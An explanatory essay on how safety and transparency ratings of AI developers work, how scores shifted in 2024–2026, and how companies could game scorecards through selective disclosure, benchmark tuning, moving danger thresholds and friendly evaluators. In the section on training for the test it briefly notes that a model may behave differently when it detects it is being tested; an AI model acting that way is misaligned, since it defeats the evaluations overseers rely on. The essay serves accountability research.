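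The 2024 reports are the clearest case of a rating changing what AI developers did, because companies first published these facts in documents they wrote for the index. But the rise doesn't show that companies had become more open in their ordinary dealings with the public, since a company that answers 17 new questions for a researcher may still omit the answers when it launches its next product.

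### The fall in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Some indicators became harder to satisfy. A company used to get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, a company need only name its five largest sources of each kind of data, and can get a point for explaining that a supplier holds the information.

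The number of companies that wrote their own reports also fell, from 14 to seven. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part and received no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and two others never replied. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer.

The researchers compiled reports for six important companies that had not sent one, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. These six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. One reason for the gap is that companies can include unpublished facts that researchers can't find on the internet. Companies unwilling to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

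Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something anyone could find, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies without reports do seem more secretive, but this gap is much smaller than the two-to-one gap in total scores, so much of the larger gap probably comes from the reports.

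The list of companies changed too. The four that the index rated for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22 points. The average for the nine companies rated in both 2024 and 2025 fell from 55 to 49. The overall average fell by 17 points, so about two-thirds of that fall comes from rating different companies. Even the remaining six points may reflect the stricter indicators.

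That small average drop also conceals large movements in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the history of the index, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Six companies have been in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
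| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

Amazon and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had the lowest scores of the six companies in 2023 and gained the most in 2024. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but the two companies could also have gained more because they had the most left to disclose. Regression can't explain why Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom, because it moves high scores towards the average, not past it.

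### Facts that companies stopped publishing

A better test of whether companies have become more secretive is to look at what the same company disclosed on the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues give several examples of companies disclosing less:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data; computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training | None of these |
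| OpenAI | Which company's computers it used (Microsoft's); how it enforced its rules on use | Not the computer provider; much less on enforcement |
| Meta | Number and type of chips used in training; which topics the model should handle with restrictions | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number; nothing similar on topics |
| Amazon | A promise to warn customers of new versions and give them time to switch | A statement that it does not publish its procedure for new versions |
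| Mistral | The flagship model itself, which anyone could download | A flagship model that nobody can download |

Changes in the indicators can't explain these losses. Missing reports can't either, except perhaps in Mistral's case, because the other four companies wrote their own reports in both years and could have repeated the information in the second.

Wan and colleagues chose these examples only as illustrations and did not count every gain and loss. The examples also concern different models, so in most cases a company withheld a fact about its new model rather than deleting one about its old model. Meta's total of 7.38 million chip-hours may be as useful as the number of chips for estimating how much electricity the training took. Mistral's entry records a change in what it sells as well as in what it discloses.

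Wan and colleagues connect the losses to AI's move from a research field to a commercial market. Google wrote that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, especially when combined with other facts about the model. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk, because authors and publishers are suing several developers over copyright. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and a few points on a transparency index are a weak reason to publish a list of data sources when a lawsuit can cost that much.

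### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Five companies in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. All five scored between 31 and 46, well below the three leaders and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

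Amazon's history fits this idea. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 the next year and has stayed near there. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, almost entirely because of Amazon. Among the other four, the gap fell from 18 to 13, then rose to 15.

Meta's history fits less well, since a company that watches its rank would be unlikely to let its score halve in a year. Besides any wish to avoid embarrassment, the five companies all compete with one another, have large legal departments, and publish similar rules for users, which earn similar points. Wan and colleagues say they know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

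The second half of the suggestion, that large developers gain little from a high score, has better support. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and companies of that kind averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, so it has a reason to ask what the developer trained it on, which someone planning a holiday with a chatbot usually doesn't. IBM advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, and it evidently took the index seriously, since its report used the format of the researchers' examples for almost every answer.

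Customers can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts more weight on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency than on incentives across the industry. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, IBM scored every point and two companies scored none, so the market evidently allows either approach.

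### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release.
- Current harms, including results on safety tests and how the company protects users' privacy.
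- Safety frameworks, which are a developer's published policies on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Existential safety, which is how well the company has prepared for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing, including the company's public position on safety laws.

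The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers and news reports. They also send each company a questionnaire, which had 35 questions in 2026. A panel of seven academics and policy experts reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in each area, though not every expert grades every area. The institute has no formula for combining the indicators within an area, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades for each area. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

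An expert panel can notice things that a checklist would miss, such as a policy that sounds strict but commits the company to nothing. But a company's grade may also change because an expert has changed her mind or because the panel has a new member, as it did in 2026. The six areas count equally, so a company that goes up by a full letter in one of them adds only 0.17 to its overall score.

### The grades in summer 2026

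| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
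| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute had graded before, four got a lower grade in this edition than in winter 2025, and only Meta got a higher one. The institute still listed the edition among the recent projects on its home page in early December 2026.

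Letter grades can make small changes look large. A C+ requires a score of 2.3 and a D+ requires 1.3. OpenAI missed its previous grade of C+ by 0.02 points, and Meta reached its new grade of D+ by the same margin. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's score changed more than Meta's. Both companies had a D in the winter, which means they scored at least 1.0 but less than 1.3, so Meta gained at most 0.32 points and xAI lost at least 0.35.

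The institute credits Meta with a safety framework that explains in more detail how the company identifies risks, and with rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and the institute had added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use. xAI got an F for current harms. The overall grade doesn't show how much of xAI's fall comes from worse practice and how much from the missing answers or the new indicators.

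All five companies that answered the survey rank above the four that didn't. As with the FMTI's reports, this could be because answers reveal good practices that outsiders can't see or because companies with good practices are more willing to answer. The institute also counts answering the survey as one of its indicators. But answering doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

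Mistral rejected its grade, telling the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops users from retraining a model in ways that remove its safeguards, which is very hard once users have their own copy. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Business schools and hospitals made similar complaints about the data after poor results, though that doesn't make Mistral's complaint wrong.

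### Weaker promises to pause

Some developers used to promise in their safety frameworks to pause if their models came close to a danger limit, even if no other company paused. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did so in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Members of the panel called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

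These four companies hold the top four places in the safety index, yet each weakened its original promise. Anthropic's overall grade was the same before and after its change. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, so they had no such promise to weaken.

The companies argue that a developer that stops alone gives up its lead and may not make anyone safer, because its competitors carry on. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The institute objects that none had committed to going first or said what would trigger or end a pause. The law deans who disliked the U.S. News ranking had a similar reason not to go first.

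A company that never meant to pause alone is more honest if it removes its promise to do so. A rater that scores only transparency might credit the company for this, but one that scores commitments should mark it down, because the public now has less to hold it to.

### Two raters that disagree about Meta

Other organisations rate the same developers with different results. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. SaferAI placed Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch placed them in the opposite order.

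The two raters probably disagree because SaferAI grades only a company's written framework. A company can do well by setting out clearly how it would recognise a dangerous model, even if it employs few people who could make the model safe. AI Lab Watch also looks at work outside the framework, such as published safety research, and Google DeepMind has a stronger record there than Meta.

The AI Safety Index grades the two kinds of evidence separately, and its grades support this explanation. On safety frameworks, which the institute's own panel grades using SaferAI's list of indicators, Meta is only one step behind Google DeepMind, with a C- against a C. The gap is wider in most other areas, including risk assessment (D+ against C+) and information sharing (D+ against B-).

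ESG raters disagree partly for the same reason. To a reader who knows what each rater covers, the disagreement here suggests that Meta is closer to the leaders in its written plans than in its other safety work. Either ranking alone would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of safety in general.

### Whether the ratings caused the changes

Raters cover almost all of the few leading AI developers, so researchers can hardly compare rated developers with similar unrated ones, as they did with other companies when KLD widened its coverage. Bommasani and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to tell why a company changes its disclosures, because companies seldom explain their reasons and usually have several.

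Eight of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition of the FMTI had been in the first edition, and six had not. Both groups averaged between 55 and 60 points, so companies that had already been publicly rated were no more open than newcomers. This comparison is rough, and it doesn't show that the first rating had no effect. The newcomers had also agreed to take part, could read the indicators in advance, and wrote reports for the index, so they too had been exposed to the rating process, though later than the others.

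Face recognition offers a cleaner comparison. In 2017, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those three systems and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the Amazon and Kairos systems had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017.

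Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that the first three companies had not been unusually bad to begin with. With only five companies, something else about the first three could still explain the difference. The researchers tested the products themselves, so a company could not do better by publishing a new policy. The result is therefore better evidence about public tests of AI systems than about scorecards of documents.

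Interviews are another way to learn why companies change. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen (2022), who studied an index that ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She read the rater's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies.

Most of the evidence that the FMTI has influenced companies comes from the people who run it. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes to prepare their 2024 reports. They also credit the 2025 edition with prompting new disclosures about how companies protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

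In 2023, many American developers promised the Biden White House that they would protect their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this by 31 December 2024. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures.

The two counts cover different companies and apply different standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). But a company that first describes its security in a report for the FMTI, or in reply to the FMTI's researchers, is probably responding to the index. Companies earn the point by describing their security measures, so the new disclosures don't show that model weights are any safer.

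The longer and more detailed safety frameworks that the AI Safety Index praises are harder to credit to ratings. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for developers of foundation models.

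Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. The European code uses the same term for a risk that developers should address, which suggests that the law influenced the addition. A rating could have encouraged Google to update the framework, but the code better explains this particular addition.

Laws will make future ratings even harder to interpret. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and the FMTI's researchers designed their data indicators to match the official template for that summary. Scores on those indicators should rise in the next edition even if no company cares about the index. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the AI Safety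 Index finds more independent audits in 2027, the increase could not be credited to the index.

Ratings may also influence companies through the law. Wan and colleagues say policymakers drew on the first FMTI for the AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. If so, the index may have influenced companies that paid no attention to their own scores, much as Bui thought published pollution figures had influenced oil refineries through state rules.

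Researchers could learn more by comparing facts that the FMTI stopped scoring with facts it kept, instead of comparing companies. Suppose that in 2024, before the change, companies disclosed 40 of 50 facts in each group, and a year later they disclosed 20 of the dropped facts and 35 of the kept ones. The extra loss of 15 would suggest that they had published some facts mainly for the points. Researchers would have to exclude facts that a law requires companies to disclose. They would also have to allow for the FMTI's reasons for dropping an indicator, since companies might stop publishing a useless fact even if it were still scored.

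## How developers could game a safety scorecard, and what would hinder them

When a developer publishes a fact only to earn a point on a safety scorecard, the public still gets the information. Other ways of raising a score would give the public no useful information, or would mislead it. AI developers have already done some of the things described below, though nobody has shown that they did them to improve a score. The evidence for the rest comes from older industries, where companies sold their dirtiest plants and a dean sent false figures to a magazine.

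### Policies without practice

One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report dangers without retaliation. A company could copy the best policy in the industry and then ignore it. The institute would struggle to notice, because it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

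Some companies' practice has already fallen short of their published policies. xAI promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. This example comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's ratings. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well for quality in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, but the institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Neither case shows that the company wrote its policy to impress a rater. The index also has a separate indicator for whether employees feel safe to speak up, so a good policy alone can't earn full credit.

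SaferAI is more exposed to this problem because it scores only the written framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could earn points for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that no model would reach it in time. They also found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was not among the five that lead in capability. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may write more ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry out their promises.

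The most thorough remedy is to let outsiders see how a company really works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits based on information that the company does not publish. They describe four levels, and auditors at the higher ones take less on trust:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
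| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its filters on or off; some internal information; written statements by the company | Possible now, with early trials already done |
| 2 | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings; test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
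| 3 | Several years | Every model in full, and any area that worries the auditors | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and management, in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first level 1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. That should expose a policy that nobody follows. But audits at levels 1 and 2 are much better at finding mistakes than fraud, so they could miss results that a company had carefully falsified.

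Audits take up the time of scarce experts and company staff, and they expose secrets to outsiders who could leak them. If only some companies agree to an audit, the more responsible ones take on this work and risk while their competitors avoid both. A scorecard could offset this disadvantage by giving audited companies a better grade. However, a company could then choose the shortest and shallowest audit that earned the credit, so the rater would need to score the audit's depth and findings.

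Incident records are an easier check, because they show what happened rather than what a company planned. The AI Safety Index now uses them too. But a popular product has more incidents than an obscure one, and a company that watches its users closely finds more of them. Suppose Company A has 100 million users and reports ten incidents, while Company B has 5 million users and reports two. A has five times as many incidents, but B has four times as many per user. If B also notices only half of its incidents while A notices all of them, B's true rate is eight times A's. For catastrophes, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety, since even a careless company would probably go years without one.

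### Selective disclosure and bargaining

Every indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is worth one point, so a company can collect points for the facts that are easiest to reveal. In the 2025 edition, nine of the 13 companies named the supplier of their computing power, which Wan and colleagues consider especially easy to disclose. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities. This isn't gaming as long as readers treat the total as a count of disclosures, but the total is misleading if they think a company with 40 points has revealed 40 per cent of what matters. The researchers could give more weight to the more useful facts, though companies would then argue about the weights as well as the scores.

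Companies argue about their scores. In August and September 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and video calls. On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The final average was 40.7, so it must have been about 31 before the review.

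Some of the rise probably comes from correcting honest mistakes. When the researchers had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not written their own reports, it found relevant facts the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. They added those facts before scoring, but they may well have missed others. Some of the rise also comes from new disclosure, which the index is meant to encourage.

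The rest could be the result of pressure. The two researchers who scored each indicator disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or more than ten per company. They settled these disagreements before the companies saw the drafts, but so many debatable scores leave companies room to argue. A persistent company might win a point that a less persistent one with the same disclosure would not get. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that engaged more with them scored considerably higher, though they don't report giving in to any company. It is therefore only an inference that bargaining raised any of these scores. The closest documented parallel is at Sustainalytics, where companies can also comment on a draft of their rating.

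A rater could make bargaining visible by publishing the draft scores beside the final ones, with a reason for each change. Suppose a company gains 19 points: five for documents the researchers had missed, ten for new facts, and four because the researchers read the same text more generously. Only the last four would need a second look, ideally from someone who had not dealt with the company. Publishing this record would take extra work, and companies may be less candid in a review if they know that outsiders will read it. Wan and colleagues found that repeated private contact built trust.

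### What stricter indicators achieved

Clearer indicators also leave less to argue about. The 2025 FMTI rejects descriptions as empty as "text generation", and it has a stricter standard for evaluations that outsiders can repeat. Earlier editions left that standard vague, but a company now has to publish the code and the prompts (the questions or instructions it gave the model). Other researchers can try to run them, so a company can't easily satisfy this indicator with words alone.

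One of the other changes may have opened a loophole. The researchers now generally award the point when a contract forbids a company to disclose a fact, provided the company is clear about the obligation. This is fair to a developer that rents computers from a supplier that keeps its energy use secret. But a developer that wanted to hide its own energy use could agree to a confidentiality clause and earn the point without publishing a figure. There is no sign that any company has done this. The researchers could close the loophole by giving half a point for such answers, but that would also penalize companies that had no choice about the contract.

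The researchers made the indicators stricter and left only nine unchanged, so readers can't judge a company's progress directly from its totals. Suppose a company scored 60 in 2024 and 45 in 2025, but would have scored 58 in 2025 on the old indicators. Two points of the drop would then reflect the company becoming less open, and the other 13 would come from the stricter indicators. To separate the two effects for all 13 companies, the researchers would have needed another 1,183 scores, each from two people, in an edition that already took them a year. Rescoring three or four companies would take less work and give a rough idea of the difference.

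The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition. Readers can compare its editions more easily, but companies also get more time to learn what earns a good grade.

### Training for the test

Four of the nine indicators of current harms in the AI Safety Index are results on public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions such as Stanford's HELM Safety. A developer could train its model to answer those questions, or very similar ones, well while leaving it just as easy to misuse in other ways. Developers have tuned their entries for rankings of capability, but nobody has documented this for a safety scorecard. It would be hard to document because companies don't adequately disclose whether their training data contain the test questions.

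The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, producing a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

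Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each have a true score of 1,300, and chance typically moves a measured score by about ten points either way. The highest of the 27 scores will be around 1,320 on average. If the website tested that version again, its expected score would be 1,300, an example of regression to the mean. When the versions really differ, the one with the highest score may also be a better model, so it would keep some of its lead in a second test.

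Singh and colleagues also found that the largest developers received much more of the website's data, and that training on such data could more than double a model's win rate on a test with similar questions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The website's operators disputed some of the findings and denied that the system was unfair to other developers.

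In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place in the website's ranking, but the version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but the website's operators said the company should have been clearer, and they changed their rules. The Future of Life Institute uses the ranking to help decide which companies to include in its safety index.

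Safety scores can also rise when nobody has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one. Some of the same researchers then helped to build MASK (2025), a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It first establishes a model's beliefs, then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The AI Safety Index now uses a group of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind both studies, including a test of honesty under pressure.

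A rater can keep its questions secret or write new ones for every edition to prevent developers from training for the test. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, and the questions may not stay secret, since a rater that tests a model over the internet sends them to the developer's computers. New questions take experts time to write, and a lower score may only mean that this year's questions were harder. A rater could reuse a small secret set each year to measure how difficulty had changed. Even if the questions stay secret, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

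Developers currently have little incentive to cheat on benchmarks for the AI Safety Index, because current harms are only one of six areas and the experts can give the benchmarks as little weight as they like. The incentive would grow if a regulator or a large customer required a particular benchmark result.

### Weaker rules outside the rated model

The AI Safety Index grades risk assessment on each company's current flagship model. One indicator is whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A developer could test its flagship thoroughly and be less careful with a model that only its own staff or a few customers use. The FMTI also rates one flagship per company, and companies that write their own reports choose the model in consultation with the researchers.

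A developer could protect its score by moving risky activity outside what the scorecard covers, much as a company might sell a polluting plant to an owner that nobody rates. No one has shown that an AI developer has done this kind of boundary shifting to protect a score, so the risk is inferred from other industries. But the opportunity exists. Brundage and colleagues list kinds of model that an assessment of the flagship can miss, including research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". Even an accurate finding about the flagship can therefore give the wrong impression of the company.

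A model may also have few safeguards for a good reason. Researchers need to study what it can do without them, and keeping a dangerous model away from the public is a precaution. The company should be judged on whether it has assessed the risks of using the model internally. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess these risks before it uses a model widely inside the company rather than afterwards. The institute's index has an indicator on monitoring and control of models in internal use, and its questionnaire has three questions on the subject, but the institute can't check the answers.

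An auditor could check how a company uses its computing power to look for models it hasn't disclosed. Suppose the company has 100 units of computing power and the records for its listed models account for 80. The auditor can ask how the company uses the other 20. The gap may be due to bad bookkeeping, but a company that doesn't know how its computers are being used has a safety problem anyway. At level 2, auditors would also compare statistical traits of the model they tested with those of the one the public uses, which would catch a substitution like the one in Chatbot Arena.

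These checks require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, including how it divides its computing power between projects. A rater without that access can still choose for itself which model to test, test the version that customers get, and state on the scorecard that the grade does not cover internal use.

### Friendly evaluators and raters

The AI Safety Index gives credit for letting independent experts test a model before its release. The developer usually chooses those experts and decides what they see. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company could therefore hire several evaluators and publish only the most flattering report, though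 there is no documented case of this.

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute revised two questions in its company survey to ask about each evaluator's financial ties to the company, any role in its governance, and whether the evaluator depends on the company's business. Experts on the panel can now distinguish a test by an independent body from one by a contractor that relies on the company for work. But four companies did not respond to the survey, and the institute has to trust the answers of the other five.

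Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework, and then rated it. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. It also had the highest score for external audits, 90 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues disclose this tie, and the score for audits is easy to defend. G42 promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent for promising a similar review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed procedures. The more likely problem is that a company helped by the rater will know how to write what the rater wants to read. The result could be improvement if G42 keeps its promises or cosmetic compliance if it doesn't, and raters can't tell which from documents alone.

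Kevin Klyman, one of the FMTI's lead researchers, took a job at Google, which the index rates, in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all the scores by then, that he had no further part in the project, and that a colleague reviewed his work. Google's score fell by six points that year, so there is no obvious sign of favour, although other companies' scores fell too.

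Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small. Robert Trager, who joined the AI Safety Index's panel in 2026, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with two of SaferAI's raters, a leader of the FMTI and others. Other co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposal.

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers discount a score, but it doesn't remove the bias, and readers may not know how much to discount. Brundage and colleagues also want stronger rules, such as standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. But strict rules would exclude many of the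 people who know enough to do the work.

SaferAI also publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's text deserved its marks. Other raters could copy this safeguard when they score public documents, but an auditor who has seen secret ones can't publish the evidence in the same way.

### Moving the limit

Both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index give companies credit for setting measurable danger thresholds. A company can earn that credit early, then loosen a threshold as its models approach it, avoiding both the expense of the promised safeguards and the embarrassment of breaking its word.

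Something like this happened at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, and instead said it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. xAI's motives are unknown, and a draft is less binding than a final policy.

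The changes lowered xAI's scores with SaferAI, which holds every framework to the same criteria. They would have helped xAI with a rater that checked only whether the company had kept its current promises. California law can create the same incentive to promise less, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

Some revisions are justified. Suppose a company sets its limit at 80 per cent on a test of questions about dangerous viruses, then finds that ordinary people with a search engine also score 80 per cent. The limit was too low to show that a model adds any danger, and the company would be right to raise it. Raising it to 90 per cent would look much less justified if the company had no such finding and made the change in the week its new model scored 82. To judge a revision, it helps to know whether the company explained it, whether the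 company had its reasons before it had the model, and whether the new limit still guards against the same harm.

Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that companies can revise their frameworks openly. An explanation doesn't make a promise any stronger, as the AI Safety Index's panel made clear, but it lets outsiders examine the company's reasoning.

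The obvious countermeasure is for companies to publish every version of their safety commitments, with the reason for each change. This would take little effort, and a rater can keep its own copies if a company refuses. A rater could also hold the next model to both the old limit and the new one, so that a late change would bring no immediate benefit. Companies might respond by making vaguer promises from the start, since no one could tell if a vague promise had been weakened. Raters can discourage this by giving little credit for words such as "may" and "as appropriate", as SaferAI does.

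Some safety limits can loosen without any change to their text. In the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophes and safeguards failed. The promise would no longer apply once a competitor had released a model that could do the same. If several companies define their limits relative to one another, all of them can become less cautious without editing their documents. Tracking edits would not reveal this, so a rater would have to notice the relative wording and mark it down.

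### Who has to be audited

Audits could expose several of these methods, but at the end of 2026, companies in the United States can mostly refuse them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined in September, calls for companies to use independent external auditors, monitor their models' capabilities and have a board committee oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, but none of the bills has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules.

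California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest is likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter being audited at that company in the previous 12 months. An executive order later that month moved some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

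Under one of these laws, an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI does harm. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but also to look for the most lenient auditor, so the rules on auditor independence will matter.

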